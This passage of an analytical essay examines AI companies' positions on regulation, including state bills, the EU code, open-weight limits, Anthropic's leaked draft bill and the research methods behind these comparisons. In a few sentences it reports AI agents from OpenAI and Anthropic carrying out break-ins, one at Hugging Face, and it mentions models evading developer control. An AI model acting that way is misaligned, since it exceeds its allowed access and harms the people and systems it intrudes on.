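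Closed questions make opinions easy to code. The European Commission asked respondents to rate six concerns about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six ratings, so they did not have to interpret what respondents meant. But a firm that rates human oversight as very important may still object to a specific oversight requirement that would cost it money.

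Researchers have to interpret free text such as submissions and testimony. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines that expressed a common theme. Leach coded alone and reports no check by a second reader, so someone else might have found different themes. Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely and had Gemini label each submission in the full set with up to two of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate".

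Topic modelling, a cheaper method, uses software to find groups of words that tend to occur together. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) maps stakeholders' views of AI through submissions to the US government, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as an example of the method. A topic model can show that two firms both write about export controls, but it can't show on its own that one wants them tightened and the other wants them removed. Journalists' summaries have the same weakness. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists export controls among the themes on which Action Plan submissions "converge", although Meta and Anthropic wanted opposite policies for model weights.

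Researchers check their coding by having two coders label the same text and counting how often they agree. Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on worldview about 85% of the time. The 99% is less impressive than it sounds. Since 97% of the comments ended up in Civil Society, two coders who handed out labels at random in the final proportions would agree about 95% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

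kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.99 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95), or about 0.8, which is good but not close to perfect.

The 85% figure has a different problem, because two language models trained on similar text may misread a comment in the same way. Carvão and colleagues corrected a few errors by hand, including a Microsoft engineer's personal comment that Gemini had attributed to the company, but they report no systematic comparison with human labels. They also say they refined the prompt after comparing the models.

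Tran and colleagues wanted to find every source that commenters cited, and they did more checking. Four people marked the citations in the same six comments, and their agreement on where each citation was had a kappa of 0.71. They then marked up another 101 documents and tested a language model against them. The model found 90% of the citing sentences that people had marked, and 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct.

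### How far business speaks with one voice

In the EU consultation, businesses wanted slightly lighter rules than other groups. Tallberg and colleagues estimate that businesses gave mandatory requirements an average score of 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organizations (NGOs). Businesses averaged 3.92 on worries about AI, and NGOs averaged 4.60. A typical business therefore still called mandatory requirements important. But firms answered in 2020, before ChatGPT or a draft law existed, when agreeing that oversight matters committed them to very little.

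Tallberg and colleagues also compared technology businesses with other businesses. The technology group was 0.4 points less worried about AI, but the difference was only weakly significant. Its score for regulation was 4.06, against 4.22 for other businesses, a gap that chance could easily explain. Tallberg and colleagues conclude that technology businesses want rules as strict as other businesses do, but the sample included only about 50 technology businesses, too few to rule out a modest difference. The researchers also infer from the wide uncertainty around the technology group's average that its members disagree more among themselves, but a small group will have a wide margin of error even if its members mostly agree.

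Their test of competitiveness comes closer to measuring commercial interest. They expected business to differ more from other groups in countries with strong AI sectors, where companies have more to gain from a single European market. The data fit this expectation. Predicted support for regulation among businesses falls from about 4.4 at the lowest possible score on an index of AI start-ups and investment to about 4.1 at the highest. But the index scores countries, so a German bank and a German AI start-up get the same value. Fujitsu, a Japanese company, was given Belgium's score because it listed its location as Belgium.

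Carvão and colleagues found the American private sector "far from monolithic". Nearly all the companies wanted American leadership in AI and few new rules. Established suppliers of business technology such as Microsoft and IBM stressed trust and documentation, while OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, and Anthropic was unusual in wanting mandatory safety tests.

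They write that positions vary with business model, size and perceived strategic advantage, but they did not code business model. Their camps also don't match the firms' business models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold access to closed models but were in different camps, while OpenAI was in the same camp as Meta, which gave its models away.

The submissions still allow a rough test. The next table compares requests that Carvão and colleagues report with those one would expect from how each company earns money.

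| Commenter | How it earned money | What it asked for in 2025 | Fit with commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Metered access to closed models | Required testing if there is evidence of critical national security risks; stronger export controls on computing and on some model weights | Close |
| Meta | Advertising, with models given away | No export controls on open weights; federal preemption of state laws | Close |
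| OpenAI | Mostly subscriptions and metered access to closed models | Federal preemption; room for both open and closed models | Partial: free models compete with its products |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | Preemption of state laws on frontier models; rules that depend on the risk of each use | Close on preemption; its businesses conflict on much else |
| IBM | Business software and services | Light rules for open models; voluntary impact assessments; controls on the riskiest uses | Close |
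| Johnson & Johnson | Medicines and medical devices; mainly a user of AI | Voluntary standards | Poor: users gain from binding duties on developers |

The companies divide most clearly along commercial lines over open models. But Meta's and Anthropic's positions on that issue were already well known, so explaining them does not show that a theory can predict anything. Johnson & Johnson is a more informative case. Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider implies that firms using other companies' AI should want the law to require more of developers. In practice, such a firm may oppose all compulsory standards because it suspects they would eventually apply to it too.

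The worldview labels can hide what a company meant. Carvão and colleagues label both Intel and Anthropic a "Safety Advocate", but Anthropic wanted to test models for dangerous capabilities, whereas Intel was promoting security features built into the processors it sells. They also write that Amazon saw openness as a security risk, but the words they quote from its submission are about using AI for cyber defence. Amazon's cloud business earns money from hosting open models, so real opposition to them would have counted against the commercial explanation.

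The Senate hearings seem to show far more unity. Leach found three ideas throughout the industry testimony: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American values require light-touch regulation. Senators often repeated these ideas, sometimes without the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

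However, Leach was looking for common narratives, and that kind of search will mostly find what witnesses share. Leach quotes neither Dario Amodei nor Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, though both testified. The claim that witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry is also shaky. In the text, Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but the paper's own list has 21 witnesses and labels only eight simply as tech industry. Three of those eight ran start-ups and testified about election deepfakes.

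These findings are more compatible than they seem, because businesses can want lighter rules than NGOs on average while disagreeing about which rules to lighten. IBM's witness told senators to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and IBM's Action Plan submission made a similar request two years later. Google wrote that governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both requests suit a developer because they move the duty to whoever uses the model, as in the game by Laufer and colleagues. Anthropic, also a developer, asked for the opposite. A study that averages answers about human oversight could still count all three companies as supporters of regulation.

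### The sources that companies cite

Some critics think AI companies influence regulators mainly by knowing more than the regulators do. In "information capture", well-resourced companies submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea by counting the sources cited in comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. They collected 13,698 comments, then removed those under two pages, near-identical comments from mass campaigns and some other files, which left 2,664.

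Companies cited fewer sources than other organizations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Companies mostly cited websites. For every 100 websites cited in business comments, the model predicts about 17 research articles and 6 legal sources.

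Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make their general case themselves and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, anyone studying one firm's part in a consultation would also need to read its associations' comments.

Commenters of every kind cited their own work. More than half did so at least once, but 38 organizations made 55% of the self-citations. Ten of the 38 were companies and thirteen were civil society groups. Companies were not reliably more likely to cite themselves than other commenters were.

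The results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research, but they are weaker evidence about technical influence in general, because Tran and colleagues counted citations without examining how commenters used them. AI developers publish many of their safety tests on their own websites, so the study could put a long technical report about a new model in the same category as a blog post. Tran and colleagues' software also detects self-citation more completely for research articles than for websites, which could understate how often companies cite themselves. A company that sends an agency unpublished data may cite nothing.

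Tran and colleagues sorted commenting organizations using 1,012 official industry codes, then merged all the companies into a single "business/industry" group. Researchers could split that group again to test whether chipmakers behave differently from advertisers. But the codes describe a firm's main economic activity, so they would probably not separate a developer that releases its model weights from one that keeps them private.

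### Why matching text does not prove influence

In a submission, a firm publicly endorses a position to an audience it hopes to persuade. In 2025 that audience was an administration that disliked regulation. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) notes that many common themes in company submissions fitted the administration's pro-industry stance. Tech Brew (2025) counted 22 uses of the word "freedom" in OpenAI's 15-page document.

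In 2023, Altman was among the executives who said publicly that AI needed regulation. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy". The two statements are compatible, since a company can want one federal rule and no state ones, but a researcher who read only one would get a one-sided view of what OpenAI wanted.

Two submissions may also share a source. Carvão and colleagues quote the phrase "voluntary—rather than compulsory" from both Johnson & Johnson and the software company ServiceNow. Unless this is a quotation error, the companies probably borrowed from the same draft, perhaps a trade association's, and it would be a mistake to count them as two independent opinions.

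A match between a company's request and a later policy is weak evidence that the request influenced the policy, as the Action Plan shows. Several companies asked the White House to reduce the burden of regulation, and OpenAI, Meta and Google all wanted federal preemption for this reason. A plan that promised lighter regulation would match their submissions closely, but officials had this aim before they received any comments. President Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, two weeks before the consultation opened. The consultation page of NITRD, the federal research programme that helped run the consultation, states that the plan was meant to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI innovation.

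Suppose, for illustration, that the plan had a 95% chance of promising lighter regulation if officials ignored the companies' comments, and a 98% chance if they took the comments seriously. A researcher who initially thought the two cases equally likely should raise the probability that officials took the comments seriously from 50% to about 51% after seeing the promise.

Tech Brew reports that Vice President JD Vance wanted to move away from "hand-wringing about safety", so the chance of the plan adopting Anthropic's proposal for required testing might have been 2% without the comments and 10% with them. If the plan had adopted it, the same researcher's estimate should have moved to about 83%. Preemption is a better test than lighter regulation in general, because an administration can dislike burdensome rules without overriding state laws.

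The order of events can also rule out a claim of influence. To show that senators absorbed the industry's belief in inevitability, Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, that the AI genie was out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the idea from Dally's testimony. He could have picked it up earlier from someone else in the industry, but the metaphor is common enough that he may have thought of it himself.

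Research on other kinds of regulation is mixed on whether comments change rules. In the literature Tran and colleagues review, early studies found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence. Later studies with more data found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more effect on final rules.

An agency may cite a comment without changing its rule in response. The political scientist Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will hold up in court, and they often cite comments they have rejected. The influence of comments on AI regulation is even harder to judge, because many of the 40 consultations that Tran and colleagues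 studied have not yet produced a regulation to compare with the comments.

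## Comparing firms' positions on particular rules

Firms can choose what to write about in a consultation, but when they respond to a bill or a code, they address the same text at about the same time. This makes it easier to trace differences between their positions to differences between the firms. Five disputes between 2024 and 2026 allow this comparison: three over state bills (two in California and one in New York), one over a European code, and one over whether the US federal government should restrict open-weight models.

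### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. Firms objected most to the liability provisions. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model then helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer could have been liable even if someone else had misused the model or modified it at low cost.

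Meta objected that under the bill, nobody could release an open-weight model without taking on unmanageable liability. It was more exposed than its rivals because it could not monitor or recall its Llama models. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal and that the bill would drive companies out of California. Most of its revenue then came from consumer subscriptions, so it had few business customers to share the liability with. Google opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

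Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, including by removing most enforcement that could take place before any harm had occurred. After they made many of these changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

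Musk's support is hard to explain commercially, because xAI sold a chatbot to consumers and faced the same liability as OpenAI. But Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI. He was also suing OpenAI and may have enjoyed opposing it.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the liability provisions. It required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as KQED reported in September 2025, when Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it. Anthropic gave competition as one reason, writing that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". This is the reasoning of the testing game, in which a firm wants a rule because it can't trust its rivals to be careful. Anthropic later said that responsible developers already followed the required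 practices. The bill therefore required little change from Anthropic, so the endorsement is weak evidence of the firm's beliefs.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 and asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it, within weeks of announcing a super PAC for California elections.

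The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade associations representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also criticized it, partly because he thought large fines for technical violations might hurt smaller companies. That objection was weak, because the act covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version rewritten to resemble SB 53, which OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed.

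Anthropic thus preferred laws that require disclosure to laws that let a state block or punish a release. But in 2026 it supported a Massachusetts bill with stronger enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the version Anthropic supported required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI had earlier urged legislators to consider a requirement like one in an Illinois bill. Both companies sell closed models, and by then OpenAI was earning nearly half its revenue from businesses, so something other than release policy must explain why they disagreed.

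### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, and developers who sign it agree to assess and reduce severe risks before and after release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

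Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. It had considerable commercial exposure, because duties that continue after release are hard to meet for a model that anyone can copy. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. This choice could have been commercial, since copyright claims over training data can be very expensive, although a firm that wanted to save on compliance might have been expected to sign the transparency chapter instead.

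Google signed despite worrying that the code could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. Signing added fairly little burden for all these firms, because the AI Act applied to them anyway and the code gave them a simpler way to show compliance. A refusal is better evidence of a firm's position than a signature, because refusing risked closer attention from regulators.

Mistral's signature is the surprising one. In 2023 it helped persuade the French government to resist binding duties on general-purpose models. In early July 2025 its chief executive joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. About a week later, Mistral said it would sign the code. It sells to European companies and governments, which may value a supplier that regulators trust, but anyone who viewed Mistral mainly as an open-weight developer would have expected it to refuse.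 No Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories.

### Open weights in July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They also considered making it harder for American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot and other Chinese developers had an interest in keeping those companies as users, but their views on the American proposals are too poorly documented to compare with those of American firms.

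Twenty-five companies and groups published a letter on July 24 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and IBM among the signatories, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would gain most from a crackdown, did not sign. This seemed to clearly support the commercial explanation. Two days earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

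Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only one left defending a business model that all three companies depend on. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's business model changed between Friday and Monday, so their business models cannot explain the change in position. They may have wanted to avoid standing apart from most of the industry, including Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI depends on.

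Signing also committed them to little. The letter's supporters wanted closed models as well as open ones, and both Google and OpenAI had released some open-weight models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions unattributed claims that OpenAI kept lobbying against open weights after signing. If those claims are true, OpenAI's lobbying fits its commercial interest better than its signature does.

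The essays that company heads published that month are harder to compare because each author chose his own question. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded testing body, which Google could easily afford, though Google's own models would be tested. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that open models improve security and spread innovation. Such models also raise demand for Nvidia's chips. Mark Zuckerberg, whose advertising business benefits when AI is cheap and widely used, argued that broad access protects against control by a few companies and governments.

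Sam Altman of OpenAI took a position between the two sides. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that he wanted the United States to lead in both open and closed models, and that he said he was "glad to see this" on the day the letter appeared. According to Axios, he also told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition in which employees of leading developers called for international tools to slow AI development. Altman wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control those tools. This position let OpenAI support openness in general while favouring a national framework whose details it had not specified.

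In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei explained why he refused to sign the letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he doubted the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might let someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defences could take years.

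Anthropic's chief executive also publicly opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He argued that a ban would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, but acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. Commercial interest does not explain this position, since the ban would have helped Anthropic's sales.

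But the measures that Amodei did support would also help Anthropic. He wanted stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This could still burden open developers more, because a closed developer can add filters and monitoring to a model that fails, while an open developer has to make the weights themselves safe. Anthropic therefore lost less by giving up the ban than it might seem.

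### How often the predictions were right

The next table compares eight firms' positions with those their business models would predict. A case is marked "unclear" when the firm's businesses or the rule's provisions lead to conflicting predictions or only a weak one. The table excludes positions that a firm took only through a trade association. It treats xAI as a consumer business in 2024 and 2025. By 2026, xAI was also renting computing capacity to Anthropic, which makes its interest in open weights harder to predict.

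| Firm | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed | EU code | Limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mixed prediction; cautious support: unclear | Predicted for; endorsed: hit | Predicted for; criticized: miss | Predicted for; signed: hit | Predicted for; refused the letter: hit. Opposed a ban: miss |
| OpenAI | Predicted against; opposed: hit | Predicted against; opposed: hit | No position counted | Lukewarm prediction; signed: unclear | Predicted for; signed the letter: miss |
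| Google | Predicted against; opposed: hit | No position counted | Only through associations | Mixed prediction; signed: unclear | Mixed prediction; signed the letter: unclear |
| Microsoft | Only through associations | No position counted | Only through associations | Predicted for; signed: hit | Predicted against; signed the letter: hit |
| Meta | Predicted against; opposed: hit | Mixed prediction; mild approval: unclear | Only through associations | Predicted against; refused: hit | Predicted against; signed the letter: hit |
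| xAI | Predicted against; supported: miss | No position counted | No position counted | Lukewarm prediction; signed one chapter: unclear | Mixed prediction; supported the letter: unclear |
| Mistral | No position counted | No position counted | No position counted | Predicted against; signed: miss | Predicted against; signed the letter: hit |
| Nvidia | No position counted | No position counted | No position counted | Small stake | Predicted against; signed the letter: hit |

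The business-model theory was right in 13 cases and wrong in 5, with 7 unclear. Random guessing would get about 9 of the 18 clear cases right. Many of these positions were also well known before anyone wrote down predictions to test, which biased the test in the theory's favor.

A much simpler rule, that Anthropic always supports restrictions and every other firm always opposes them, is also right in 13 of the 18 cases, and it ignores how firms earn money. It wrongly predicts that Microsoft would reject the European code, but correctly predicts that OpenAI would sign the open-weights letter. The business-model theory's identical score is therefore poor evidence that business models explain firms' positions. The theory needs to explain differences among the other seven firms, and its clearest success so far is explaining why Microsoft signed the code while Meta did not.

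The score also depends on the date and on how we classify each firm. OpenAI would have counted as a hit on the Friday of the open-weights letter. If we classify Google simply as a seller of closed models, as Axios does, its signature becomes a sixth miss.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 the news site Politico published details of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft shows what the company wanted more clearly than an endorsement does, because Anthropic chose the wording.

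Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

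Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if a foreseeable and imminent disaster would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

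Advocates of AI safety were among the angriest critics of the draft bill. thezvi collects many of their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. It would stop states from suspending a dangerous model, while requiring the federal government to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer.

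Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, compared the draft with the policy framework Anthropic had published in June. The framework opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores argued that the draft was weaker, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden any state laws.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other leading developers had. But he thought it was weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives. He also warned that without government licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome reviews. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold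 for government action* (2026) points out that the power to block models would not cover other harms, such as fraud.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied two days after the leak. He said the draft put existing ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company would like to see. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his reply. Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws to give states a clearer role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. He also said Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators. He defended court review as a guard against abuse of the power to block models, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use it.

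Cimino also said that the damage threshold came directly from California law, but the draft uses it for a different purpose, which weakens that defence. SB 53 uses the threshold to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for and disclose, whereas the draft uses it to decide when the government may stop a model. Requiring planning only for very large disasters makes sense, but a government might reasonably want to stop a model that put 40 lives at risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents developers had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. Those incidents included a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

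Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to want limits on the government's power to stop a model. In June 2026, the government had forced it to take its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks. The company was earning about $890 million a week that quarter, though it is not public how much of this came from those models. Anthropic also had a political reason, since the Pentagon had blacklisted it in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. Bullock suggested that someone who took safety seriously might still not trust the executive branch with broad emergency powers.

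It is unclear whether the draft bill would have prevented the June shutdown. The government had used export controls, which Cimino said the bill would not replace. But Politico reported that the bill would bar every agency except Commerce from having a model suspended.

The testing game predicts that a careful developer would want strong enforcement against its main rivals, but Anthropic's draft had weaker enforcement than a bill already in Congress. This suggests that, at least in this draft, the company cared more about limiting the government's power over its own models than about ensuring that its rivals' models could be stopped. Cimino's promised revisions could change that.

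### The charge of capture through fear

Gold reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025 and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Months earlier, he had agreed that job losses and loss of control over AI were legitimate worries, but said that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes him as saying there was "an agenda here that people should be concerned about".

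In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. This is the best evidence against Sacks's original charge, because the exemption protects small competitors. Amodei also wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms.

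The argument about customers is only partly convincing. Start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models are its customers, but start-ups that train their own advanced models are its competitors. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test could cover a well-funded newcomer with little revenue, which SB 53's heaviest duties would not. According to the Russian-language news report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), Sacks complained that the draft bill's lower threshold for advanced models could affect much of Silicon Valley. Still, a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford safety staff.

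In August 2026 Sacks attacked proposals by Amodei and Hassabis to test models before release. He called them a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences, and predicted long queues and a loss to China. Mandatory testing would delay releases, but Anthropic's would be delayed too. At its third-quarter revenue, each week's delay to a model that raised sales by a tenth would cost Anthropic about $130 million in sales. It would profit from mandatory testing only if the rule delayed competitors more or kept some of them out of the market.

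By September, Amodei had called for developers to slow down together, Altman had agreed, and Sacks had a different argument. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks told them to "go ahead" because their companies were already a duopoly at the frontier. He argued that customers and the risk of lawsuits already gave both companies reason to be cautious, so neither needed regulators to approve its models.

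Either company could slow down alone, but it might lose customers to the other, which is why a careful firm might want a binding rule. Sacks suggested that they simply agree not to build superintelligence, yet in the same post he mocked the idea that they needed relief from antitrust law. Antitrust law is one thing that could make such an agreement between competitors risky.

Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, because of what he described as its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. This objection deserves more attention than his talk of blackmail. Critics who wanted stricter rules than Sacks also worried about evaluators who depend on the developers they examine, and Anthropic's draft would have let developers choose and pay their evaluators.

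Anthropic's warnings have sometimes hurt its business. The Decoder attributes the June shutdown partly to Amodei's warnings about his own models, though Axios attributes it to a dispute with the White House over how serious a security flaw was. If The Decoder is right, raising fears is an unreliable way for Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 made warnings about loss of control harder to dismiss as invention.

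Sacks has not shown that Anthropic caused the state laws he objected to. Wiener wrote the stricter SB 1047 before SB 53, without Anthropic's full support, so he was already interested in regulation without the company's encouragement. No federal law based on Anthropic's proposals had passed, so Sacks could not cite one as evidence of regulatory capture. He has a better case that Anthropic would profit from some policies it supports, particularly chip controls and action against distillation.

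Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its profits, while critics of the leaked bill accused the company of wanting weak rules for the same reason. Both could be partly right, since a firm can gain from restrictions on its competitors and from limits on the government's power over itself. But because a profit motive could lead a firm to support either strict or weak rules, citing that motive explains little unless the accuser says which provisions the firm would support and which it would oppose.

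### Too few firms, and beliefs that came first

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their characteristics often occur together. A firm may release open-weight models, sell mainly to businesses, have a public benefit structure, own a cloud business, or have founders who say they started it because of AI's dangers. These five yes-or-no traits allow 32 combinations, and eight firms can represent at most eight of them. When the same firms share several traits, comparing the firms cannot show which trait influences their positions on a rule.

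Anthropic refused to sign the open-weights letter. It was the only one of the eight firms that had released no open-weight models, so its release policy would explain the refusal. But its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI also set it apart, and either would explain the refusal equally well.

Founders' beliefs further complicate the comparison, because they can determine both a firm's business model and its policy positions. Founders who think powerful models are dangerous may keep their models closed and support mandatory testing. Closed models and support for testing would then go together even if the need for revenue had no effect on what the firm told legislators. Amodei says he has held his views on open weights consistently for years, which would fit this explanation, though years of running a company that sells closed models could also have reinforced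 them.

This problem is smaller for firms whose main business existed before the debate over AI safety. Huang's views on open-weight models do not explain why Nvidia started selling chips, and Meta sold advertising long before it trained a chatbot. In the table, the predictions were right in all 7 clear cases for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but in 6 of 11 for Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, which were founded to build AI. Commercial interest may therefore predict the older companies' positions better, and founders' beliefs may matter more at the newer ones. But seven cases from four firms are very little evidence, and the pattern became visible only after the scoring was done.

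## Interviews and coded news reports on channels of influence

Firms usually make their positions on a bill public, but they do much of their work to change it in private. A lobbyist may persuade a congressional aide over dinner to drop a clause, leaving no public record of the conversation. If the aide later joins an AI company, no document will show whether the prospect of that job affected the aide's earlier decisions. Researchers studying how firms influence policy therefore interview people who work close to policymaking, or collect journalists' findings.

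### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews about US AI policy, held in January and February 2024. Two were with current and former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts in the EU and the UK. The researchers promised anonymity and contacted nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Excluding these people avoided the companies' official answers, but it also left out those who know best what companies have tried. Most of the interviewees were not in government either, so they would have seen few private meetings with officials.

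Wei and colleagues distinguish direct channels of influence, which act on policymakers, from indirect ones, which act on people policymakers listen to. They sort the direct channels into four groups:

- personal engagement, such as lobbying or deliberately slowing down a procedure
- incentives, such as donations and the prospect of a job
- information, meaning what policymakers know and which problems they discuss
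- culture, meaning shared loyalties, friendships and admiration.

The indirect channels run through academics and think tanks, the media, private auditors and standards bodies, and public opinion. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels, asked what was missing, and then asked which channels mattered most in AI policy.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, information management in 9, and status and media capture in 7 each. These numbers count the interviews that treated a channel as important and don't measure how well the channel works. Only one expert mentioned information overload, in which companies flood officials with more material than they can assess. This fits the later finding that companies cite fewer sources in their comments to US agencies than universities and civil society groups do.

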